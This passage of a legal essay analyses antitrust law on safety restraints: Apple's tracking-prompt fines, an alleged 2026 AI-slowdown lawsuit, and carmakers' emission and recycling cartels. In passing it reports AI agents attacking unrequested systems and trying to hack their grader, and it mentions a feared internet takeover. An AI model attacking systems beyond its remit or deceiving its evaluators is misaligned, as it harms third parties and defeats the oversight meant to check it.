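Apple has had less success defending a privacy rule in Europe. Since April 2021, its App Tracking Transparency system has required apps to show a prompt asking permission to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. The French competition authority and the Italian Competition Authority (2025) both found that Apple had abused a dominant position through the system. The French authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and the Italian authority fined it €98.6 million that December.

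Neither authority objected to protecting privacy. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* accepts that Apple may go further than privacy law requires, but describes the way it did so as neither necessary nor proportionate. Consent given through Apple's prompt wasn't valid under French data protection law, so app publishers had to ask users again with their own prompt. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, although a single refusal was enough to block it. This hurt small publishers most, because they depended on data from other companies' apps, while Google and Meta had plenty of their own.

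Apple also applied looser consent rules to its own apps. At first it didn't ask their users for consent, and later it asked only once. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, the Italian authority found that the stricter rules for others gave Apple's advertising business an advantage.

The authorities could also point to a better design. France's data protection regulator advised that small changes to the prompt would remove the second request and keep the protection, and the Italian authority found that a single step would protect users just as well. Epic had no regulator supporting its proposal, but a plaintiff with evidence like this might have passed even the American test for alternatives.

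Apple said it would appeal the Italian fine (TechCentral.ie, *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*, 2025). Its French appeal was still undecided in April 2026 (*Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*). Apple settled a similar case in Germany in August 2026. It will remove wording that might discourage consent and let apps combine the two requests (Tsai, *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, 2026). Apple still maintains that its rules were lawful (Rechsteiner, *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*, 2026).

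### An AI developer acting alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to an AI developer that decides on its own not to release a model, and Section 2 could apply only if the developer had monopoly power or was close to getting it. If the developer releases the model on terms that forbid certain uses, customers have to accept a contract. The trial judge in Apple's case thought Section 1 didn't cover a contract that one side imposes on the other, but the Ninth Circuit held that it does.

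Even then, most plaintiffs would fail to show harm to competition. By one count that the Ninth Circuit cites, about 90 per cent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 ended at that first step. Several companies sell capable models, so a customer who dislikes one developer's terms can usually go to another. The developer would face more legal risk if it dominated the market or if its terms shut out competitors.

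Suppose a dominant developer sells an agent that works with add-ons from other companies. A malicious add-on could steal the user's files, so the developer reviews every add-on and bans other add-on stores. This is close to Apple's situation, and most of Apple's defence would apply. The developer would need evidence that customers chose the agent partly because of the review, or used it more because they trusted it. It would also have to hold its own add-ons to the same standard, at least in Europe.

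American law might then protect the ban even if users would be better off without it. Suppose the review prevents $5 a month in expected losses for each subscriber, but banning other stores raises the price of add-ons by $2. If the developer admitted stores that did their own reviews, prices would fall by $2 and the losses prevented would fall to $4.50. Subscribers would be $1.50 better off. But a court might decide that 90 per cent of the protection isn't "virtually as effective". The final balancing wouldn't help either, because the court would compare the ban's $5 benefit with its $2 cost without considering the better alternative.

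### Safeguards that protect strangers

The defence is much weaker for a safeguard that stops a model from helping to attack a hospital. The Ninth Circuit accepted security as a defence because it attracted customers, and this safeguard may put some customers off, such as the security companies that want Mythos instead of Fable. A survey about safety in general, like Apple's, wouldn't show that this safeguard attracts others.

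An AI developer could also defend all its safeguards together, as parts of one trustworthy product. The district court treated Apple's safeguards in a similar way, counting the removal of pirated apps as a kind of security without asking how much of the benefit went to users and how much to the companies whose work had been copied. A careful plaintiff would try to prevent this by challenging only the safeguard that protected non-users. Courts can accept part of a justification, as they did when they agreed that Apple deserved payment for its intellectual property but not that this explained its 30 per cent rate.

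European law may accept such a defence more readily. In its published reasoning, the Autorité de la concurrence treated privacy as a legitimate aim without asking whether it helped Apple sell phones. Preventing attacks on hospitals could presumably be a legitimate aim too, but Apple's prompt protected its own users, so the authority didn't have to consider the aim of protecting anyone else.

A developer acting alone will seldom need to justify a safeguard that protects people other than its customers, because few plaintiffs could show that it harmed competition. The larger problem is that the safeguard may not protect those people. A subscriber who wants an agent that is careful with files can buy one, whatever other developers sell. But one developer's caution protects a hospital much less if an attacker can use a competitor's model, although it helps somewhat if that model is less capable.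 Apple could defend its restrictions because Google remained free to offer something different, but when AI developers have that freedom, an attacker can choose a model with weaker safeguards. If developers closed that gap by agreeing on a common safeguard, they could no longer claim to be acting alone.

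## The lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, so that subscribers will get less for the same monthly price. The companies could answer that subscribers will get safer models. If the case reaches that question, a federal court in California will have to decide whether a safer model is a better product.

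### From the June essay to the complaint

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic suggested in it that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's offer to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. Anthropic saw little point in pausing alone, since that would mainly change which company led.

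In July executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement saying that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

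Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Huamani, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

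The other companies' leaders answered the essay the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) summarizes the complaint's account of their responses. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. On 14 September, Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The subscribers sued on 18 September.

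The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

### The overcharge

The plaintiffs in this case allege slower improvement at an unchanged price, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. As Levine explains, they argue that a subscription buys the developer's best current models and the improvements that follow. If rivals agree to improve their models more slowly, they argue, the subscriber pays the same for less than competition would have delivered. They call this a quality-adjusted overcharge in the complaint.

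The FTC made a similar argument about the ads on Facebook and Instagram, and lost partly because the apps had kept improving. AI models will keep improving too, so the plaintiffs have to compare them with the better models they say companies would have built without the slowdown.

Suppose a chatbot's monthly value to a subscriber would have risen by $2 every month under competition, but rises by only $1.50 under the agreement. The gap grows by 50 cents each month, so after a year the chatbot is worth $6 a month less than it would have been, and the subscriber has lost $36 in all. Treble damages would be $108. But on 18 September, six days after the essay, the loss would have been about one cent. It would have been zero if improvements arrive only with new releases and the companies had not yet delayed one.

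The plaintiffs concede that the agreement has not yet affected the companies' products, but they say it has already changed what the companies plan to invest in and release. That may be enough for an injunction, because section 16 of the Clayton Act allows one against "threatened loss or damage". Damages under section 4 require an injury that has already happened, so the damages claim was weak when they filed it. It will grow stronger if the companies slow down while the case continues.

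Measuring the slowdown would be hard even after a year. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If an agreement stretched this to six months, models would handle tasks four times as long after a year, instead of eight. An economist could measure a gap that large if competition would have kept AI on the four-month trend, but Amodei's essay gives reason to doubt this. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer and expects that progress "will still seem fast" after companies slow it. Models could therefore improve faster than in 2025 and still more slowly than they would have without an agreement.

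The companies' own release plans would be better evidence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about eight weeks after the essay, but a court cannot infer much from that timing without knowing when Anthropic had planned to release the model.

Subscribers also differ in what they lose. A programmer might pay a lot for a model that can work on longer tasks, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes might never notice the difference. If many subscribers lost nothing, the court could refuse to let the plaintiffs represent them all in one class.

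### Evidence of an agreement

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani. They don't object to companies slowing down separately, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover. So an injunction could forbid the companies to coordinate, but it couldn't make any of them go faster. Ending the agreement would help subscribers only if at least one company would have kept up its speed without it.

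Price-fixing cases often depend on leaked emails or a former executive's testimony. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that this complaint has neither and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' posts as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for the waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating and that this was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for it shows they meant to go ahead regardless.

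The statements are less clear than the lawsuit alleges. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was about outside evaluators. The limits on progress came in the second step, for which Amodei wanted government support. Altman said he would not wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean safety measures that OpenAI takes by itself. None of the reported statements includes a rate of progress, a starting date or a model to delay.

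Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, an antitrust complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Conduct that each company might well have chosen independently is not enough. Four executives who say on the same day that AI is moving too fast may simply share an opinion. But competitors rarely announce that they would all like to improve their products more slowly, and a judge might think that this alone deserves further investigation.

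The allegations about private contacts seem more promising. The plaintiffs say that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But rivals may lawfully work together on many things, including petitioning the government, and the July statement was partly a petition. The plaintiffs accept that the companies can ask for regulation or for an exemption. They would need evidence that the working group had discussed how fast to develop AI.

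The plaintiffs have less evidence against SpaceXAI than against the other companies. Neither the July statement nor Lehane's confirmation, as reported, included SpaceXAI, so the claim that it took part in the alleged agreement rests largely on Musk's post.

### Why an effective pause resembles a cartel

The argument for coordination is that a developer that is careful alone will lose ground to its competitors. Felstead quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others that calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would.

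Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. If both rush, each earns $7 million. If both spend another month on testing, each earns $10 million, because neither takes customers from the other and both have fewer accidents to pay for. If only one of them waits, it earns $4 million and the other earns $14 million. Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, although each would earn more if both waited than if both rushed.

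The same numbers would apply to a price-fixing cartel if "wait" were changed to "charge a high price". Showing that developers face a collective action problem therefore doesn't show that solving it would benefit their customers or anyone else. Like a cartel, a pause is also difficult in practice because each member needs to know that the others are keeping their word.

The Alaga and Schuett scheme, in which failed safety tests trigger pauses, shows how a pause becomes a legal problem. Suppose Developer A's model fails a test for dangerous hacking ability, and A notifies the other developers. If Developer B stops work on a similar model only because the result alarms it, there is no agreement, but A can't rely on B to stop. If B has promised to stop until A has dealt with the danger, A's failed test keeps B's product off the market, even if B's model has passed every test.

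Separate contracts with an outside auditor, which Felstead finds easier to defend, would still work much like an agreement between the developers. Toys "R" Us lost a similar case in 2000 after persuading toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had conspired with each other at the retailer's urging, partly because they had been unwilling to restrict sales unless their competitors did the same. Anthropic's offer in June also depended on its competitors doing the same.

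In Felstead's view, the features that make a pause work also prove an agreement. Developers have to commit themselves, notify each other, allow verification and face consequences if they break their word. Anthropic added in its June essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Putting these terms in writing would give a plaintiff useful evidence.

In Buist, the companies can point out that the alleged agreement has no such terms, which is a good argument that they never agreed to anything. But if the court finds an agreement anyway, the lack of those terms will make it harder to justify. A vague understanding to go slower, with no required tests and nobody checking, could deprive subscribers of new capabilities without making the models any safer.

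### Whether slower improvement limits output

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, whether the companies can make arguments about safety at all will depend on whether the court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) that agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. The pause that Anthropic discussed in June would easily fit that description, since developers would stop releasing new products.

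Amodei's plan is harder to treat as a restraint on output. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The companies could sell as many subscriptions and answer as many questions as before, so a court that measures output in units sold might find no reduction. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as a restraint on both output and quality, so their case doesn't depend entirely on showing a reduction in output.

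Catalano v. Target Sales (1980) may help the subscribers. Beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers interest-free credit. They had not agreed on a price for beer, but the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal per se because free credit is equivalent to a discount. A subscriber could argue that improvements included in the monthly fee are also equivalent to a discount. The comparison is imperfect because the interest on a beer bill can be calculated, while the value of an improvement is uncertain, and a slowdown might benefit the subscriber in other ways.

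The NCAA case also helps the companies somewhat. Despite its general statement, the Court used the rule of reason because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules. AI developers don't need each other in that way, so the companies would do better to argue that judges have too little experience with agreements about the pace of AI to condemn such agreements without a full hearing.

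Felstead suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by test results more leniently because AI's worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. That argument might persuade a judge to hear the companies' justification, but it would not do much to persuade the judge to accept it, because the engineers' case lets courts give little weight to benefits for people outside the sale.

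### Whether subscribers get a better product

Under the rule of reason, the companies could use the plaintiffs' theory in their own defence. A subscriber's quality-adjusted price falls if the model gains more in safety than it falls behind in capability, and the idea of a quality-adjusted price doesn't favour capability over safety. According to Stan, the complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, but that concession does little to weaken the plaintiffs' case, since good motives don't excuse an agreement that harms competition.

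Suppose the slowdown saves $4 a month in damaged files, from the start, for the subscriber whose monthly loss grows by 50 cents every month. For the first eight months, the savings exceed the loss. After that, the missing capability is worth more each month than the saved files, and after 16 months the total losses equal the total gains. The defence therefore weakens over time if safety improves only once but the slowdown continues. The companies would have to show that safety kept improving, or that faster progress would have made the models increasingly dangerous to their users. A single delay for testing would be easier to defend, because the subscriber's monthly loss would stay constant instead of growing.

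Amodei's reasons for slowing down largely concern harm to people other than subscribers. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Subscribers use the internet too, so they would benefit from preventing this. But they would benefit just as much if they cancelled their subscriptions, so the protection doesn't increase what they would pay for a subscription.

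Some of the safety work would help users more directly. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to hack the program grading them. An agent that deceives its grader may also deceive a customer, who is even less likely to notice. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of research into problems like this would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is a general view about risk, and the companies would need evidence about the products that subscribers buy.

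The defendants would also have to explain why each of them couldn't do the work alone. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for it "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plaintiffs quote this phrase, which is awkward for the defence because a developer that took its time would gain an advantage if customers were willing to wait for a safer model.

The companies could reply that customers can't tell how safe a model is, so caution doesn't win business even when customers want it. A court might answer that developers should publish their test results. The companies could also reply that developers are competing for more than current customers. Whoever builds a better model first can use it to help build the next one, so a short delay could put a developer at a disadvantage even if every customer preferred caution. That seems a fair description of the industry in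 2026, but it is very close to the engineers' argument that competition itself is dangerous.

Amodei has also said for years that AI companies can compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". The plaintiffs could quote this too, since rivals have less reason to outdo one another once they have agreed on a common standard. His later account of this race also gives the defence little support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that there is "sometimes" a similar effect with customers. Competition for staff may make AI safer, but the companies would have to show that subscribers value the result.

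The plaintiffs could then propose less restrictive ways to make models safer. Felstead's 2025 paper discusses joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires the companies to agree on how fast to improve their models. The plaintiffs could also propose Amodei's first step, because Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also argues that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through self-serving private agreements. That argument is about the public, while his clients' legal claim is that they paid too much for a chatbot. A court that disregarded his safety argument would be treating it the same way it would treat one from the companies.

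### Exemptions, guidance and legislation

Amodei asked for a waiver that would cover conversations. AI companies have sought a broader exemption that would cover the slowdown itself, and the Trump administration called that request "moat-digging", according to Law360. The phrase suggests that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. A slowdown by the leading developers would not do this on its own, and Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up". The protection would have to come from something else, such as safety rules that smaller companies could not afford to follow.

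Trump asked why the companies would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley's objection is closer to the plaintiffs'. He told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to the exemption but not to safety talks between the companies. They call the companies' request "a ruse" but propose a way to structure such talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

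Law360 reports that Europe's competition chief thinks competition reduces the risks of AI, but has also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. These views are compatible if competition reduces the failures that customers notice and regulation addresses the rest. A senior US official was less committed, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

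An expert on the Chamber of Commerce's November panel objected to offsetting competitive harm with "non-competition benefits". That expert would presumably reject a defence based on protecting the internet, but might not reject one based on fewer deleted files.

In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Several respondents to the agencies' inquiry into collaboration guidelines have since asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. Such guidance would help the companies get their arguments heard, but it wouldn't establish that safety counts as a benefit to buyers unless the agencies said so, and even then it wouldn't bind a court.

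It also wouldn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, as the Buist plaintiffs have done without help from the agencies. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation and treble damages could lead a company's lawyers to advise against a collaboration that would have survived in court. He would therefore like a narrow legal mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. He opposes a general exemption.

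Legislation could remove most of the antitrust problem, since complying with a statute is not an agreement between rivals. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic said in June that it expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic has already begun to follow parts of the framework, and because it is doing so unilaterally, those steps also fall outside section 1.

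Under a law like this, nobody would have to prove that slower progress was good for subscribers. Congress could decide to slow AI down for the sake of people who never use it, even if users were worse off.

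## Carmakers' agreements on pollution control

The companies in the AI slowdown lawsuit could argue that slowing down would protect the public. Carmakers have faced three antitrust cases over actual or alleged agreements that would limit such protection. In each case, the agreement was not to outdo one another on a feature that mostly benefits people who didn't buy the car, such as cleaner exhaust. The authorities settled the first case and imposed fines in the other two, and they didn't have to measure the harm to those people in any of the three.

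### Smog devices

Car exhaust caused about 60 per cent of US air pollution in the 1960s, according to Time's *Autos*, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to develop antipollution devices together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It alleged that they had worked together to delay the devices, beginning as early as 1953. The department had considered criminal charges but decided against them.

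The companies had allegedly agreed not to compete in researching, making or installing pollution-control devices, or in buying other people's patents on them. The Ninth Circuit's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) lists three motives that private plaintiffs later alleged. The plaintiffs said the companies believed a device would raise a car's price without attracting buyers. They said the companies also worried that the first to perfect a device would win exclusive contracts with government purchasers, and that a working device would lead to laws requiring it.

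The first motive alone wouldn't explain an agreement. Suppose a device adds $50 to the price of a car and prevents $200 of damage to other people's health and crops, but benefits the driver by only a few cents. Ordinary buyers won't pay for it, so each carmaker would leave it out even without an agreement. The other two motives explain why carmakers would still want one. A city buying police cars might insist on the device, and a state that had seen one work could require it on every car. Because governments cared about smog, competition could have helped people who breathed the air even if private buyers didn't care.

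The companies settled in October 1969. They admitted nothing, paid no fine and did not have to do more research. Under the consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, they had to stop sharing confidential information about emission control. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), they also had to stop conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. New York City appealed, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) left the settlement in place. A modified decree replaced it in 1982, again without a trial.

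No court ever found that the carmakers had conspired, so the case is better evidence of what prosecutors will challenge than of what judges will condemn. The ban on sharing information is still striking, because shared research sounds like the most harmless kind of cooperation, though it can weaken the incentive to do research. If every company must hand its discoveries to its rivals, none can get ahead by making one, and each may prefer to let the others pay for the work.

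### The farmers' suits

States, cities and farmers brought their own suits against the carmakers. The farmers, a proposed class of more than 115,000, said that smog had reduced their harvests. All the plaintiffs wanted treble damages and an injunction. The carmakers appealed to the Ninth Circuit after the trial judge refused to dismiss the claims. At that stage the appeals court had to assume that the allegations were true.

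Section 4 of the Clayton Act gives treble damages to anyone "injured in his business or property by reason of" an antitrust violation. The Ninth Circuit read this as two conditions, the first of which was an injury to a commercial interest. The farmers met this condition because growing crops is a business. The states and cities did not, because they complained of damage to public property and of public spending rather than losses to any business they ran.

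The farmers did not meet the second condition, that the injury happen "by reason of" the violation. The judges asked which area of the economy had lost competition, and whether the plaintiff's business was in it. The carmakers had allegedly stopped competing over pollution-control devices, which the farmers neither made nor sold. The court said the farmers were "not even on the firing range". On the same day, the Ninth Circuit applied this ruling to ten Chicago aldermen who had sued on behalf of their city's residents.

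The court ruled out damages even for crop losses that the farmers could prove smog had caused. The carmakers conceded that an inventor or a manufacturer of pollution-control equipment was within the affected area. A manufacturer that lost $1 million in sales of smog devices could therefore have sought $3 million in damages, but farmers could not have sought any damages for $100 million in lost crops.

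The judges drew the line so tightly for a practical reason. A literal reading of section 4 would let everyone whose loss traces back to a violation collect three times that loss, and courts had refused for decades to read it that way. The judges thought the federal government was the right plaintiff when the public as a whole had suffered. If the government had not pursued its case vigorously enough, they thought it was up to voters and Congress to respond.

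Section 16, which governs injunctions, doesn't mention business or property, and an injunction carries no threat of ruinous damages. The court therefore let all the plaintiffs seek one, including the farmers. It compared them to members of minorities whom estate agents had conspired to shut out of housing. Those people could ask a court to stop the conspiracy but could not claim treble damages for it. The judges took no position on whether the farmers should get an injunction.

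It was also unclear what an injunction could add to the consent decree. Back in the trial court, the carmakers argued that an injunction could address only their own threatened conduct, which the decree had already stopped. The judge replied, in a later opinion also called *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, that the wording of section 16 clearly covers threatened loss. Even on that reading, the farmers could not have recovered the value of crops they had already lost.

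The Supreme Court has since changed the law on both kinds of claim. In Reiter v. Sonotone (1979), it held that consumers who overpay suffer an injury to their property, so they can sue for damages without owning a business. This includes AI subscribers. In Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat (1977), the Court required plaintiffs to show "antitrust injury", a loss of the type that the antitrust laws exist to prevent and that results from what makes the conduct unlawful. Cargill v. Monfort (1986) extended this requirement to injunctions. The farmers lost money because the air was dirty, not because they were buying or selling in a market with too little competition, so a court today might well refuse to let them seek even an injunction.

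### Cleaning better than the law required

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had colluded over exhaust cleaning from June 2009 to October 2014. Their diesel cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Drivers had to refill the AdBlue tank periodically.

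The companies agreed on the size of these tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue the average car would use. Together, these decisions limit how well the system can clean the exhaust. For example, if a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use one litre per 1,000 kilometres. Using 1.5 litres over the same distance to clean more thoroughly would require a 24-litre tank or a refill about every 10,700 kilometres.

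EU emission standards set a minimum, and carmakers were free to do better. The Commission called this "over-fulfilment" and treated it as something the companies should have competed on. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, by sharing their plans the companies had removed any uncertainty about whether a rival would try it. Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of competition policy, said the companies had the technology to clean emissions beyond the legal limits. PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion* reports her argument that by colluding they had denied consumers the chance to buy less polluting cars.

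The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, about €875 million in all. Daimler would have owed around €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

Volkswagen complained that the Commission had imposed the fines even though no customers had suffered any harm, according to the Daily Sabah. That is no defence under EU law, because the Commission classed the agreement as an infringement "by object", which is conduct harmful enough by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The EU treaty specifically prohibits agreements to limit technical development. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* adds that the companies would have been liable even if they had shown that they never carried the agreement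 out.

The Commission therefore didn't determine whether any of the cars cleaned their exhaust better than the law required, or whether they would have cleaned it better without the agreement. Without it, carmakers might still have chosen smaller tanks and longer ranges, using as little AdBlue as the law allowed, because drivers notice a smaller boot and frequent refills but can't see nitrogen oxides. The Commission wrote that the companies had restricted competition on "product characteristics relevant for the customers". That phrase clearly covers refill ranges, but it's less clear that it covers cleaner air. The Commission treated both as things that rivals must compete on and didn't ask what customers would have paid for either.

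A person whose asthma got worse might have a better claim in Europe than the farmers had in California. European courts must accept a Commission decision as proof that the conduct took place and was illegal. In Otis v. Land Oberösterreich (2019), the EU's Court of Justice also held that people can claim for losses from a cartel even if they neither bought nor sold in the market concerned. The claimant, an Austrian regional government, had made loans for housing construction and said a cartel of lift manufacturers had made the loans larger. But someone with asthma would still have to prove that the cars would have been cleaner without the agreement, and that the difference made their asthma worse.

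### What the carmakers could still do together

In the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the competition department also sent the companies a letter about the parts of their cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue further. It accepted a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, so that any bottle or pump would fit any car. It accepted a joint software platform for dosing because each carmaker would decide for itself how to set the doses. It also did not object to common minimum quality requirements for parts, since each company could demand more.

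These examples suggest that AI developers could build a filter together that detects requests for help with a cyberattack, provided that each developer chose how strict to make it. A shared minimum strictness would also be easier to defend than a shared maximum. The comparison is imperfect because a minimum strictness would directly affect what customers could do with the model, whereas the department pointed out that the minimum requirements didn't appear to determine how well the exhaust systems worked.

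The letter also allowed the carmakers to prepare a common position on future emission laws, as long as they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. The American decree of 1969 had forbidden something close to this. The difference probably reflects what the prosecutors in each case thought the companies had been doing, since a decree can forbid normally lawful conduct that a company has misused.

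### Silence about recycling

On 1 April 2025, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both fined carmakers over the treatment of old cars. The law required cars to be at least 85 per cent recyclable and manufacturers to tell buyers about it. From 2002 to 2017, nearly all the large carmakers agreed not to advertise that their cars exceeded this minimum. Most of them also agreed not to disclose how much recycled material their new cars contained.

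A car's recyclability is of little practical use to its buyer. The benefits come when someone scraps the car, often many years and several owners later, and the last owner could already hand in a worthless car free of charge. An employee who handled recycling policy at Opel, then owned by General Motors, told investigators that recycling did not seem important to customers.

The companies nevertheless tried to avoid competing on recyclability. The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) reports that after Nissan advertised its Leaf electric car as 99 per cent recyclable, the other carmakers saw such claims as "highly competitive in nature". Representatives confirmed at a trade association meeting that 85 per cent was the most they would declare. An Opel employee wrote in 2012 that "the only way to avoid competition,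 is to stick to the legal requirements". A Ford training presentation described recycling as "a non-competitive item within the industry" and concluded that Ford should not aim to exceed the law.

The Ford employee whom the CMA interviewed about that presentation gave another explanation, that the company could do more for the environment in other ways. The Opel employee said that carmakers feared an advertising race that would end in absurd claims. That worry has some basis, because recyclability is a credence attribute, one that buyers cannot verify even after purchase, and a company could exaggerate it with little risk of customers finding out. But the companies could have addressed this by agreeing on how to measure recyclability. Instead, they agreed not to advertise figures above 85 per cent, even when they were true.

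An employee of Jaguar Land Rover explained that the companies would avoid publishing figures on recycled content that "could be used to set legislative recycled content quota targets". They were keeping the information from lawmakers as well as from buyers. As in the smog case, a company that showed what was possible might have led governments to require it of every carmaker.

The theory of harm in the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* is that buyers could not fully compare how green the cars were, which could have affected their choice, and that companies may have had less incentive to invest in greener designs. The European Commission thought the companies intended this. According to its statement, reprinted in Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, they wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling, which could lower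 the pressure on the companies to go beyond the law. Neither authority had to show that any buyer would have chosen a different car, and the CMA says it made no finding about effects on customers.

The EU fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association a total of about €458 million. The CMA, the British regulator, fined ten carmakers and two associations a total of £77.7 million. Mercedes-Benz, which had reported the agreements, paid nothing. Both sets of fines also cover a more ordinary cartel, in which carmakers agreed not to pay the companies that dismantled old cars. The CMA lists its fines for each agreement separately, and about £62 million of its total was for the agreement on advertising. The European Commission reduced Renault's fine because Renault had asked to be exempt from the part of that agreement about recycled material. This suggests at least one company expected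 to gain customers by advertising its use of recycled material.

### Why more protection gets no matching credit

The carmakers would have had more trouble defending an agreement to protect the public than the authorities had condemning these agreements to do less for it. If carmakers agree to leave out the smog device that costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage to other people, buyers save $50 and other people lose $200. An agreement to fit the device has the opposite effects. An economist who counted only the buyers' money would approve of the first agreement and reject the second, although the first makes society $150 worse off per car and the second $150 better off.

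The authorities avoid half of this mistake because they don't do the calculation for the first agreement. In Europe an agreement to limit technical development is an infringement by object. American courts have no such category, but in the engineers' and dentists' cases the Supreme Court condemned agreements not to compete over price or service without an elaborate study of their effects. If the carmakers had left the device out only because buyers didn't want it and were glad to save $50, as they could argue, none of them would have needed a promise from the others to leave it out.

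Carmakers who agreed to fit the device would need the calculation to justify the higher price. Under the engineers' case, an American court would probably leave out the $200 because it goes to people outside the sale. European authorities can count some wider benefits under their tests. When the CMA announced its fines, it said its "door is open" to competitors who want to work together to help the environment.

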